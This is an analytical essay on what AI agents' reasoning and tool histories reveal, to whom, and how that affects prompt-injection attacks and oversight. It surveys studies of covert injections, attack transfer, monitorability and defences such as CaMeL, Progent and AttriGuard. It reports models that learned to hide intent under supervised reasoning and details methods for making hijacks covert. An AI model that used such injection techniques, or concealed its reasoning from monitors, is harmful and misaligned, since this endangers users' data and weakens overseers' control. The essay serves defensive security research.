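The American companies give several reasons for withholding the raw text, and the clearest is protection against copying. OpenAI describes its limits on reusing encrypted reasoning as "one of our safeguards against distillation". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce its abilities in languages other than English. The group says distillation is mainly a risk to model developers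 and doesn't usually endanger average users. Summaries don't remove that risk, since the reasoning that Lu and colleagues extracted from Qwen3 was only 1.25 times as effective as summaries for training a smaller model.

Anthropic also cites misuse. Its developer guide says only that summaries keep the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse". Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* adds that a model trained on Claude's reasoning could acquire Claude's abilities without its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. Such a copy could harm anyone, whereas a commercial rival's copy mainly hurts Anthropic. Neither explanation mentions attackers who read reasoning to improve an injection.

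When OpenAI released o1, it gave a different reason for hiding the model's reasoning. It said in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it wanted to monitor the reasoning, which would work only if the model could write freely. OpenAI therefore couldn't train the reasoning to follow company policy or please users, and it didn't want to show users reasoning that lacked this training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

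If users could read the inbox assistant's reasoning and complained that it was rude about their emails, the company could train the assistant to write more polite reasoning. But this kind of training can change what a model writes without changing what it does. OpenAI found that models whose reasoning was strongly supervised could learn to hide their intent and continue to misbehave.

Hiding the reasoning from users removes one source of this pressure, but training can still create it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses an accident in some of OpenAI's training runs for recent models, in which the language models that scored each attempt could read the reasoning of the model being trained. According to the review, Anthropic made the same mistake with several models, including Mythos and Opus 4.6.

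A summary relieves some of the pressure to make an agent's reasoning pleasant to read, because a company can make the summary more polite without changing the reasoning itself. This pressure also doesn't justify keeping the raw reasoning from auditors, who would have no interest in making it more pleasant.

### Hijacks that the final reply leaves out

A user who sees only the final reply may not notice that an injection has worked. To measure how often this happens, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, ran injections on all 949 combinations of user task and attack in AgentDojo. They classed a successful injection as overt if the final reply mentioned the injected action or its effects, and as covert if it didn't. The two rates add up to the usual attack success rate.

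The table compares the strongest existing attack with a new one that the researchers designed to produce covert successes. The agents had no added defences, and all figures are shares of the 949 cases.

| Model | Existing attack, all successes | Existing attack, covert | New attack, all successes | New attack, covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 29.7% | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.0% | 11.8% | 32.5% | 23.8% |
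| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6% | 9.8% | 38.5% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8% | 34.7% | 47.8% | 38.5% |

Across the four models, 71% of the existing attack's successes were covert even though nobody had designed that attack for concealment, so an attacker may get concealment without trying.

Lee and colleagues explain this by the order of the agent's steps, since the final reply tends to describe whatever the agent did last. Among 2,087 successes from existing attacks, they found that the agent had returned to the user's task after carrying out the injection in 68% of the covert cases. In 71% of the overt cases, it had gone straight from the injection to the reply. If the inbox assistant forwards the bank statement and then finishes the summary, its reply will probably be about the summary.

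The new attack includes an instruction to return to the user's task. It raised the covert success rate on every model, by 4 to 12 percentage points, but mostly by making more injections succeed. The covert share of successes rose only on Llama, and on Qwen it fell from 79% to 65%. The same instruction had a larger effect on the ChatInject attack, which agents usually disclosed. On Llama, it raised the covert share of ChatInject's successes from 8% to 70%.

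Task Shield, one of the defences in the study, checks whether each tool call serves the user's request before the agent makes it. It reduced the new attack's success rate to between 4% and 20%, depending on the model, but 74% to 96% of the injections that still succeeded were covert. On all four models, this was a larger share than without the defence. This may be because actions similar to the user's task are both more likely to pass the check and less likely to stand out in the reply.

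GPT-4o judged whether each reply disclosed the injection, and human reviewers who checked some of its decisions mostly agreed. No real users read the replies, so these figures don't measure what people would notice, and some of the overt successes might also have gone unnoticed. The models are also fairly old, and Lee and colleagues say they don't know whether the results apply to agents that show users their reasoning.

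In every covert case, a history of tool calls would have shown the injected action. The study therefore supports showing users an agent's actions more strongly than it supports showing them its reasoning.

### Does anyone read the log?

The usual reply is that users wouldn't read the history anyway. Dziemian and colleagues think both the history and the reasoning are too long to check in practice. They didn't test this, but it is plausible for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls. *What is reasoning*, a developer's blog post from August 2026, says that the reasoning of open-weight models can be "long and confusing" and that this is probably a good reason to keep it separate from what users normally see.

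But a history can be useful even if few people read it. Suppose an attacker uses the same email to hijack 300 accounts, and each victim has a 1% chance of checking their history carefully enough to notice. The chance that at least one of them discovers the attack is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%, and that person can warn the provider. If the attacker has only one victim, the chance is 1%. So a rarely read history gives fairly good protection against mass attacks but very little against targeted ones. A victim who later learns that their bank statement has leaked can also use the history to find out how.

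### What researchers and auditors lose

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour that its actions don't. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. OpenAI can still monitor its own models' reasoning, which it hides from customers. Outsiders lose this check and have to rely on the company's account of what it found.

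OpenAI has published some of its tests so that researchers and other developers can measure how easy a model's reasoning is to monitor. Outsiders can run the tests in full on an open-weight model, but on OpenAI's models they would see only summaries of the reasoning unless the company gave them special access.

The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 position paper asking developers to evaluate and report this property. Under the European Union's code of practice, such a report goes to the AI Office. The office would then know the developer's results but not necessarily see the reasoning behind them.

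Redwood Research's review shows what outsiders can contribute. The researchers discussed the grading accident with OpenAI staff, examined the company's evidence that the accident had done no damage, and mostly agreed with its analysis. That is more reassuring than the company's word alone. But the review depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and a company with worse news might not have invited outside review.

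Readable reasoning may also be getting less useful. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a method by which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does part of its reasoning outside natural language. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that monitoring written reasoning works much less well on Astra than on OpenAI's earlier Sol model, and that Astra can do more without writing any reasoning and has more control over what it does write. The post quotes Pachocki saying that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor.

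If this trend continues, raw reasoning will become less useful to both attackers and auditors. Outsiders would still have more reason to ask for access to it, because a summary can remain clear and fluent while the reasoning it summarizes becomes less informative. Someone who reads only summaries could miss the change.

### What developers lose in debugging

The developer of the inbox assistant needs much the same information as the sender of the hostile email. When the assistant ignores an injection, the developer wants to know whether it recognised the attack or overlooked it. The tool history looks the same in both cases, but only recognition suggests that the assistant would resist a more prominent injection.

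Google advises developers to read the summaries of Gemini's reasoning when the model gives an unexpected answer. Anthropic says the first few lines of summaries from Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models are more detailed, which helps people improve their prompts. Summaries from Claude Mythos Preview no longer include that detail.

Developers who use reasoning summaries depend on the provider to keep them working. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that one type of summary had started coming back empty. A reply confirms the fault on several models. Customers couldn't use the raw reasoning instead while they waited for a fix.

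Customers also pay for reasoning they can't read. Anthropic and Google charge for all the reasoning a model writes, even if they return only a summary, and OpenAI bills its hidden reasoning as output. Customers can see how much reasoning a model did, but they can't directly check whether it was useful.

Developers have objected to the policy from the start. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison wrote that, as someone who builds software on language models, he was "not at all happy" with OpenAI's original decision. A summary would be enough for many debugging tasks, such as finding that an agent misread a date. It is less reliable for studying a failed injection, because the summariser may leave out the detail that mattered, as in the geometry problem Panfilov and colleagues examined.

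### Does Kerckhoffs's principle condemn hiding?

Security engineers are often suspicious of secrecy. The classic source for this view is *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), in which the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy learns its design. Only the key has to stay secret. Armies lose equipment and spies copy manuals, and replacing a whole system takes far longer than choosing a new key.

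An agent's defence should meet the same standard. If it stops injections only while attackers can't see how the agent responds, it will fail once someone finds a leak, and researchers have found several. Kerckhoffs would have judged the defence MELON by how often attacks succeeded when the attacker knew its design, which was more often than when the attacker didn't.

But Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require a company to publish everything it knows. Many websites respond to a failed login with a message that the username or password is wrong, without specifying which. A more specific message would let an attacker find valid usernames first and then guess their passwords. Few security engineers would say the vague message violates the principle, because the password still protects the account and the message only makes guessing slower.

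One way to tell the two kinds of secrecy apart is to ask what would happen if the hidden information leaked. Suppose the inbox assistant can't forward anything to a new address until the user confirms it. An attacker who read every step of the assistant's reasoning would still need the user's approval, so hiding the steps adds a little protection to a defence that works without it. If the assistant's own judgement is the only safeguard, the company is relying on secrecy, intentionally or not, because a leak could be enough to turn a failed injection into a successful one.

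Hidden reasoning is also a poor substitute for a secret key. Users can replace a stolen key in minutes, but a company can't easily change how its model reacts to suspicious emails. An attacker who tries a wrong key learns almost nothing about the right one, but an attacker who tests an agent learns something about how the model reacts from the agent's reply, the tool history and the outcome.

How much the extra rehearsals matter depends on what else limits the attacker. Suppose an injection takes 20 rehearsals to perfect with the steps visible and 40 with them hidden. At 5 cents a rehearsal, hiding the steps costs the attacker one extra dollar. But if the provider suspends an account after ten suspicious rehearsals, the attacker needs four accounts instead of two and runs twice the risk of attracting attention. Hiding the steps is therefore more useful to a provider that watches for repeated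 attempts. The real increase is probably smaller than this doubling, since hiding the reasoning added far fewer queries in the *AutoRAN* jailbreak tests.

Kerckhoffs's principle weighs against hiding the steps from everyone. Cryptographers trust ciphers that many experts have studied and failed to break. Outside researchers can't examine an agent as thoroughly if they never see how it responds to an attack, so weaknesses may last longer. This is a reason to give some outsiders access, but not necessarily every customer.

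### Practising on open-weight models

Attackers can practise on an open-weight model, where they can read all of the reasoning. How much they gain depends on whether an injection that works there also works on a closed model.

An attack's exact wording often seems to carry over badly to other models. Jain and colleagues' replays on other models had a 12% success rate, and the Arena's Qwen3 VL attacks failed on Claude Opus 4.5. However, the Arena's organisers chose the 95 Qwen attacks they published because those attacks had failed to transfer, so this set can't be used to estimate what share of Qwen attacks would work on other models.

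An attacker can make up for a low rate of transfer by preparing several injections. If each of ten injections had an independent 12% chance of working on the closed model, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.88<sup>10</sup>, or about 72%. But the attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one injection is likely to resist others based on the same idea. The result for Opus suggests that an attacker could try all ten against a strong model without success.

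General strategies seem to transfer between models better than particular attack texts, as they did in the Arena. The attack by Lee and colleagues also used the same basic structure on two open-weight and two closed models. Without defences, its success rates were 32% and 55% on the open-weight models and 38% and 48% on the closed ones. This isn't a clean test of transfer, because the researchers had studied successful attacks on all four models before designing theirs. The two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also much easier targets than the best closed models.

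An attacker can therefore reasonably take ideas from an open model's reasoning, but can't rely on it for the final wording. The attacker would still have to adjust the injection on the closed product, using whatever that product shows.

Researchers face a similar limit. They can study in detail how an open-weight model reasons about an injection, as Jia and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B, but they can't assume that a closed model reasons the same way. Attackers can at least test their guess by sending the injection and seeing whether it works, but a researcher who wants to know why a closed model resisted needs the provider's permission to see its reasoning.

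## What should be shown, and to whom?

A provider can't stop attackers from practising on open-weight models, but it decides what its own product shows and what its agent can do. Some measures give attackers less feedback or make it less reliable. Others aim to keep the agent safe even when an attacker can read every step.

### Summaries in place of raw reasoning

A summary drops most of a model's reasoning but may keep the part an attacker needs. If the inbox assistant writes 400 words about the delivery notice, a good summary might be "The notice contains an instruction from its sender, so I will ignore it." That could help the attacker rewrite the notice almost as much as the full text would. Nobody appears to have measured the difference for injections.

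Summaries appear to offer little protection against copying. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model expanded reasoning summaries from commercial models, including Claude and GPT-5 mini, into approximations of the original reasoning. After further reinforcement learning, another model trained on this text did about as well as one trained on the full reasoning.

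Summaries also have drawbacks for users. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* that summaries remove intermediate steps that help people follow and check the work. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) adds that a summary can introduce false statements and obscure important steps. Ding and colleagues would instead rewrite the reasoning so that it keeps its information but makes poor training material. That might suit a company worried about copying, but it would do little against injections, because an injection attacker wants the information itself.

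### Refusals that don't name the trigger

After its test on Comet, Guardio advised AI browsers not to explain exactly why they stop: "When you have to stop, stop! Don't talk." An attacker who sees only the final reply would then learn little more than that the attempt failed.

There is weak evidence that refusals help attackers. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR, a jailbreak method that rewrites a request after each refusal, against a filter on incoming requests. Of the attacks that succeeded, 12% did so on the first step, 36% by the third, 80% by the fourth and all of them by the fifth. They conclude that accurate refusals guide the attacker. But the figures cover only successful attacks, so the total had to reach 100%, and they include no comparison with an attacker that ignored the refusals.

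Saying nothing about an attack can also hurt the user. If the assistant silently leaves the delivery notice out of its summary, the user may open the notice and follow its instructions. The user also can't report an attack they never hear about. A message such as "I ignored an instruction hidden in the delivery notice" would largely solve both problems without revealing which words gave the instruction away. An attacker rehearsing the attack would still learn that the assistant had read and recognised the instruction, which is useful but limited information.

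A provider could also explain the first few blocked instructions on each account and then switch to the short message. Most users would rarely reach the limit, but an attacker rehearsing an attack would reach it quickly. With three explanations per account, an attacker who needed twenty would have to open seven accounts. There seems to be no published test of either version.

### Redacted or delayed logs

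Public logs need different treatment from a user's own history. A project that runs a coding agent on public bug reports could publish the result immediately and release the agent's steps a day later. An attacker who needs eight rounds of feedback would wait eight days instead of perhaps an hour. The delay is less effective against an attacker who tests many versions in parallel each day.

The same delay would be a bad idea in the inbox assistant, because a user whose assistant has just forwarded a bank statement needs to know immediately.

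Redaction removes the sensitive parts and keeps the rest. The strongest case is for deleting encrypted reasoning before anyone publishes a session, as Panfilov and colleagues advise on privacy grounds. They add that companies have a second reason to delete it, because attackers can copy a model's reasoning much more easily when they can harvest the encrypted blocks from public datasets and logs. No one appears to have measured how much redaction or delay slows an injection attacker.

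### Limits on repeated probing

An ordinary safety filter judges each message separately, so an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. A stateful filter remembers earlier messages, groups similar ones and becomes stricter as suspicious attempts accumulate. According to *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026), the idea comes from image recognition, where attackers sent long series of nearly identical pictures and ordinary users did not. Text is harder to monitor because attackers can reword a message freely and honest users often send similar requests. The paper concludes that stateful filters that rely on clustering won't prevent jailbreaking through repeated, adjusted attempts.

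An email assistant would have to compare the messages it reads rather than its users' requests, because many people ask for an inbox summary every morning. Newsletters could cause false alarms because each issue looks much like the last.

The limit on attempts would also have to be low. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks. Gray Swan's attack tool, Shade, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Allowing ten attempts instead of a hundred would have roughly halved its success rate.

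Some defences fail after fewer tries than that. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave an adaptive attacker up to 200 tries against several of them. The attacker beat one, MELON, in 82% of cases, and half of those successes took ten tries or fewer. A limit of ten tries would still have let the attacker succeed in about 41% of cases.

The usual attack success rate can fail to show what a limit achieves. If a defence forces attackers to make 50 queries instead of 5, and they have 200 available, the success rate may not change. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a measure that gives less weight to successes that took more queries. It was designed for jailbreaks, but tests of injection defences could use it too. Those tests would also need to include an attacker with several accounts, since using them is the obvious way around a limit.

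### Deliberately misleading feedback

A provider could also give attackers false feedback. ProAct, the jailbreak defence that Zhao and colleagues propose, works in three steps:

1. A model checks whether the protected model has refused a request. If it hasn't, the answer goes through unchanged.
2. After a refusal, a second model receives a short summary of the request and writes a decoy, which looks like a harmful answer but contains nothing useful. Many decoys are strings of emoji or code, with a note claiming that they contain the instructions.
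3. A third model judges whether the decoy is convincing and, if not, asks for a better one.

An automated attacker that accepts the decoy as a success stops searching. On HarmBench, ProAct reduced the success rate of X-Teaming, a strong multi-turn attack, from 54% to 29% against GPT-5-mini and from 99% to 64% against Qwen2.5-32B. Averaged over four attacks and four sets of requests, the drop ranged from 11 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model.

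The researchers don't report testing the decoys against an attacker who knows about them. Such an attacker could decode the text and find nothing in it, or keep attacking after an apparent success.

Ordinary requests need little extra computing, about 377 tokens each. Scores on IFEval, a test of how well models follow harmless instructions, did not change. But decoys appear only after a refusal, so IFEval is a poor measure of the effect on honest users whose requests the model wrongly refuses. They would receive nonsense presented as an answer, which is worse than a refusal.

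Decoys look even less suitable for injections. A sender who rehearses on their own account also controls the address the bank statement would go to, so they can see that nothing has arrived. Decoys would also needlessly alarm real users, because the assistant would falsely tell them it had forwarded their bank statement.

### How defenders use the trace

A company that withholds traces from outsiders can still use them to find attacks first. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. The attacker sends a proposed injection to a simulator, which runs the victim agent and returns its full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the injection and repeats the simulation several times before settling on a final version.

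In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and the agent sends the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI used attacks like this to retrain the agent and released the new version to all Atlas users. It also uses the traces to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

OpenAI says its own attacker has an "asymmetric advantage" over outsiders because it has access to reasoning that the company doesn't disclose. That is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't report the attacker's success rates with and without that reasoning, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

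OpenAI described a much larger effort in July 2026 in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). It trained an attacker against many defending models, some of which were learning at the same time. The attacker can usually change one tool output or a few files. After a query, it sometimes receives the target's full run, and it often receives the probabilities the target assigned to each token.

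In a preliminary test with an untrained attacker, revising after each query worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, and the gap widened with more queries. The attacker received the run, the probabilities and comments from judging models together, so the test doesn't show how much the trace alone helped. The trained attacker also learned to write injections that imitate the target's reasoning, much like those Illendula and colleagues wrote for their tests.

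GPT-Red also practised on a simulation before successfully attacking a live AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office by posing as a trusted administrator. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In a test that OpenAI had kept out of training, based on the Gray Swan competition, GPT-Red succeeded against the new model less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 did less well on some other unseen attacks, resisting between just over half and 89% of them. Wallace and colleagues say robustness "remains far from solved". A different attacker might also find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses.

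### Training against attackers that adapt

Two academic projects from September 2026 also train the defence against an attacker that keeps changing. In CoER, the attacker reads only the agent's visible steps. Zhang and colleagues first trained the attacker on successful examples, then trained attacker and defender against current and older versions of each other. Finally, they fine-tuned the defender on examples of stronger models completing tasks safely under attack.

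On Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 41.3% to 0.2%, and the share of tasks the agent completed without being compromised rose from 39.6% to 76.2%. Attacks still succeeded 25.8% of the time after the joint training, so most of the drop in attack success came from the last stage. When four saved attackers had two tries each, at least one try succeeded in 4.97% of cases.

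CoER looks less secure against an attacker from outside the project. On AgentLAB, a separate benchmark where GPT-5.4 wrote the adaptive attacks, CoER cut the attack success rate from 37.4% to 14.1%. The final stage, which had made a large difference in the main test, accounted for less than two percentage points of that drop. CoER's own attackers share the defender's base model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that different attackers could expose other weaknesses.

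The project also roughly measures how much visibility helps an attacker. Against the undefended model, the trained attacker succeeded 38.8% of the time with full feedback and 29.6% when it saw neither the agent's trace nor the history of its own attempts. When it lost only the updates on the agent's behaviour, it succeeded 36.8% of the time. Watching how the agent reacted to the latest injection therefore seems to explain only a small part of the nine-point difference. The attacker had also learned to rely on this feedback during training, so the drop might have been smaller for one trained without it.

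CoDeL trains agents to resist injections that take effect late. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, rewrote 48 standard attacks so that the harmful action came several ordinary steps after the agent read the injection, without changing the attacks' goals. The attacks' success rate against TSGuard, a filter that checks each step, rose from 8.3% to 54.2%. CoDeL's automated attacker therefore favours successful injections that the agent acts on late. After each round of attacks, the defender trains on its failures, with separate rewards for refusing the injection and for making progress on the user's task.

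On AgentDojo, CoDeL cut attack success against Qwen2.5-7B from 36.4% to 4.2%, while training against a fixed set of attacks cut it to 9.7%. CoDeL also did best on two sets of adaptive attacks it had not trained on, with attack success rates of 8.1% and 12.4%, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% for the next-best defence in each test. However, these adaptive attacks still succeeded against CoDeL about two to three times as often as the fixed attacks did.

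### Defences that can work in full view

A model trained to resist attacks relies on its own judgement, which an attacker can study. A stronger design would limit what the agent can do, regardless of what the attacker knows.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL separates the user's instructions from untrusted content. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against a security policy. For an inbox summary, the plan would be to list the messages, read them and summarise them. It would contain no forwarding step, and the delivery notice couldn't add one even if its sender had read the whole plan.

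The protection makes the agent considerably less useful. Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL's original results, in which it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, He and colleagues found a larger loss. CaMeL stopped every fixed attack but completed only 38% of tasks without an attack, down from 58%, and took 165 seconds per task instead of 11.

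CaMeL can't stop an injection from making a summary false, since that requires no forbidden tool call. Its developers also showed that it can leak data indirectly. For example, an attacker may be able to trigger an error that depends on private information, so whether the agent continues reveals something about that information. Someone who can see the tool calls would find this easier to exploit.

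Plans also work poorly when outside content has to determine part of an action. If the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice, for example, the account number comes from the invoice. *PlanGuard* (2026), a similar defence, acknowledges this gap. It argues from its design that it would otherwise withstand an attacker who knew how it worked, but that conclusion depends on its assumptions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) tries to make such arguments precise, arguing that benchmarks "cannot show that no attack succeeds". Its definition of security allows any disclosure that the user's plan would make anyway, but not the release of secrets that only an injection would cause.

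Narrow permissions are simpler. Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. Its developers reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In tests by Narisetty and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B, attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an injection aimed at the model that updates Progent's rules, and it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But they used one handwritten template rather than a search that learned from failures, and the template's softer wording may have persuaded the agent less often. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

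Users can narrow permissions themselves. OpenAI advises people to use Atlas logged out of their accounts where possible, to give specific instructions and to read confirmation requests carefully. These requests only help if they are rare enough that people keep reading them.

AttriGuard checks what caused a tool call. Suppose the inbox assistant is about to forward the bank statement. AttriGuard reruns that step with the same user request and history, but with the emails rewritten to neutralize any commands in them. If the assistant no longer tries to forward the statement, the command probably came from an email, and AttriGuard blocks the call. If the call reappears with different arguments, another model judges whether it still fits the user's request.

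He et al. tested AttriGuard against an attacker who knew how it worked and could see the agent's inputs and outputs, the blocked calls and some of the guard's internal signals. With 200 tries per case, the attacker succeeded in 4 of 61 cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 of 61 on Llama 3.3 70B. Raising the limit to 500 tries on Gemini produced no additional successes.

Every successful attack aimed to get the agent to visit a particular website. The attacker could present the site as a source of further information, so the visit looked like part of the user's task. AttriGuard is therefore still vulnerable to attacks that request an action the user might plausibly have wanted. The researchers also left out cases in which the user had handed a decision entirely to untrusted content, such as "complete the to-do list in this file".

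The table compares the five defences. Each pair of figures gives the result without the defence, then with it. The tests used different models and attacks, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Defence | Model | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Success of adaptive attacks with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoER | Qwen3.5-9B | 13.1%, 0.4% | 78%, 80% | 0.2%; 14.1% on AgentLAB |
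| CoDeL | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.4%, 4.2% | 63%, 78% | 8.1% and 12.4% |
| CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9%, 0% | 58%, 38% | Not tested |
| Progent | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8%, 4.2% | 45%, 27% (under attack) | 2.6%, one handwritten template |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9%, 0% | 58%, 67% | 6.6% |

AttriGuard has the most relevant result for an agent whose steps are visible, because the attacker in its adaptive test could watch both the agent and the defence. However, that test used a stricter setting than AttriGuard's other results, and the stricter setting slightly reduced the number of tasks completed in a separate test on GPT-4.1-mini. CaMeL has the strongest design but no comparable test.

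### A default for each observer

A provider should first put firm limits on the agent's actions, such as requiring the user's approval for new addresses, because these limits make disclosure less risky.

Users should see every tool call, because the tool history shows hijacks that final replies often fail to mention. An attacker with an account would see the same history, but the SIRAJ experiment suggests that this would help them only modestly. Users have little need for security filter scores, so only auditors and the engineers who run the agent should see them.

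The case for hiding reasoning from users is weaker than companies' practice might suggest, because the main direct test, which involved jailbreaks, found a small effect. Providers worried about copying or private data can still reasonably withhold the raw text by default, as long as auditors can read it.

In the table below, E marks a default based at least partly on a relevant experiment or measurement, and J marks one based on judgement. The experiments withheld replies, tool calls and tool outputs together from the author of hostile content, so the evidence for those three cells doesn't show the effect of withholding each one alone.

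| Observer | Final reply | Tool calls | Tool outputs | Reasoning summary | Raw reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Show, and mention any ignored instruction (J) | Show all (E) | Show on request (J) | Show, but leave out what gave an injection away (J) | Withhold (J) |
| Author of content the agent reads | Withhold (E) | Withhold (E) | Withhold (E) | Withhold (J) | Withhold (J) |
| Tool provider | Withhold (J) | Only calls to its own tools (E) | Only its own outputs (J) | Withhold (J) | Withhold (J) |
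| Reader of a public log | Show (J) | Show after a delay (J) | Redact and delay (J) | Withhold (J) | Remove, including encrypted blocks (E) |
| Engineer at the company that built the agent | Show (J) | Show (J) | Show with private data masked (J) | Show (J) | Only for security investigations (J) |
| Outside auditor | Show (J) | Show (J) | Show with private data masked (J) | Show (J) | Show under controlled access (E) |
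| Model developer | Use for testing (J) | Use for testing (J) | Use for testing, within privacy limits (J) | Check against the raw reasoning (J) | Use for monitoring and testing (E) |
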